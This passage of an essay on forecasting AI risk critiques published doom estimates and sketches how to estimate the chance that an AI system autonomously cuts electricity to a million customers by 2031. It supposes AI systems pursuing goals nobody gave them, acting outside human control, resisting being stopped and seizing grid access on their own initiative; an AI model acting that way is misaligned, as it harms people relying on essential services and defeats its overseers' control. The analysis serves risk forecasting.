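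The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists individual estimates of the chance of doom from AI, ranging from 10% to 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls any figure a wild guess, but thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

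Someone can doubt that AI will cause human extinction and still think it could cause blackouts. Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that any AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. The first argument offers little reassurance about infrastructure, because a system can black out a city without aiming to kill anyone or being especially intelligent. The second is more relevant, since defenders with good AI tools might find an intruder sooner. Franzen worries most about people using AI to hurt others, and a power grid would be an obvious target for them.

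Axios also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But the report defines loss of control so strictly that an AI system could cut off essential services to a district for an afternoon without meeting the definition.

### The estimates that are missing

A useful forecast would have to specify the size of the disruption and a deadline. For example, it could give the probability that, before the end of 2031, an AI system will cut off electricity to at least a million customers for a day without anyone telling it to. Forecasters would have to estimate the probability that some AI system will try this, that one that tries will have the skills, that a skilled one will get the access and time, and that nobody will stop it before a million customers lose power.

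The published figures can't fill these gaps. Using the security practitioners' 33% for the first step would count the fourth condition twice, because AI that operates "outside human control" has presumably already resisted some attempt to stop it. The 28% figure is the share of respondents who were somewhat confident of regaining control, not the probability of regaining it. Mantic's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is worded unusually closely to the infrastructure claim. It covers a deployed AI system that gains access to the controls of a power grid or waterworks on its own initiative by 2045, but access alone is enough for a "yes", even if the system never uses them.

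Forecasters could also start with the probability of a broader event. Estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Suppose half of that risk comes from infrastructure failures, and harmful goals account for 2% of those failures. The probability is then 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0016, or about one in 600. If harmful goals account for 20%, it is about one in 60. Both shares are guesses, and the calculation leaves out less damaging blackouts, including most of those around the $10 billion threshold that GovAI considers more useful. The institute could replace the guesses fairly easily by asking its panel how much of the 62% comes from AI systems acting on goals nobody gave them.
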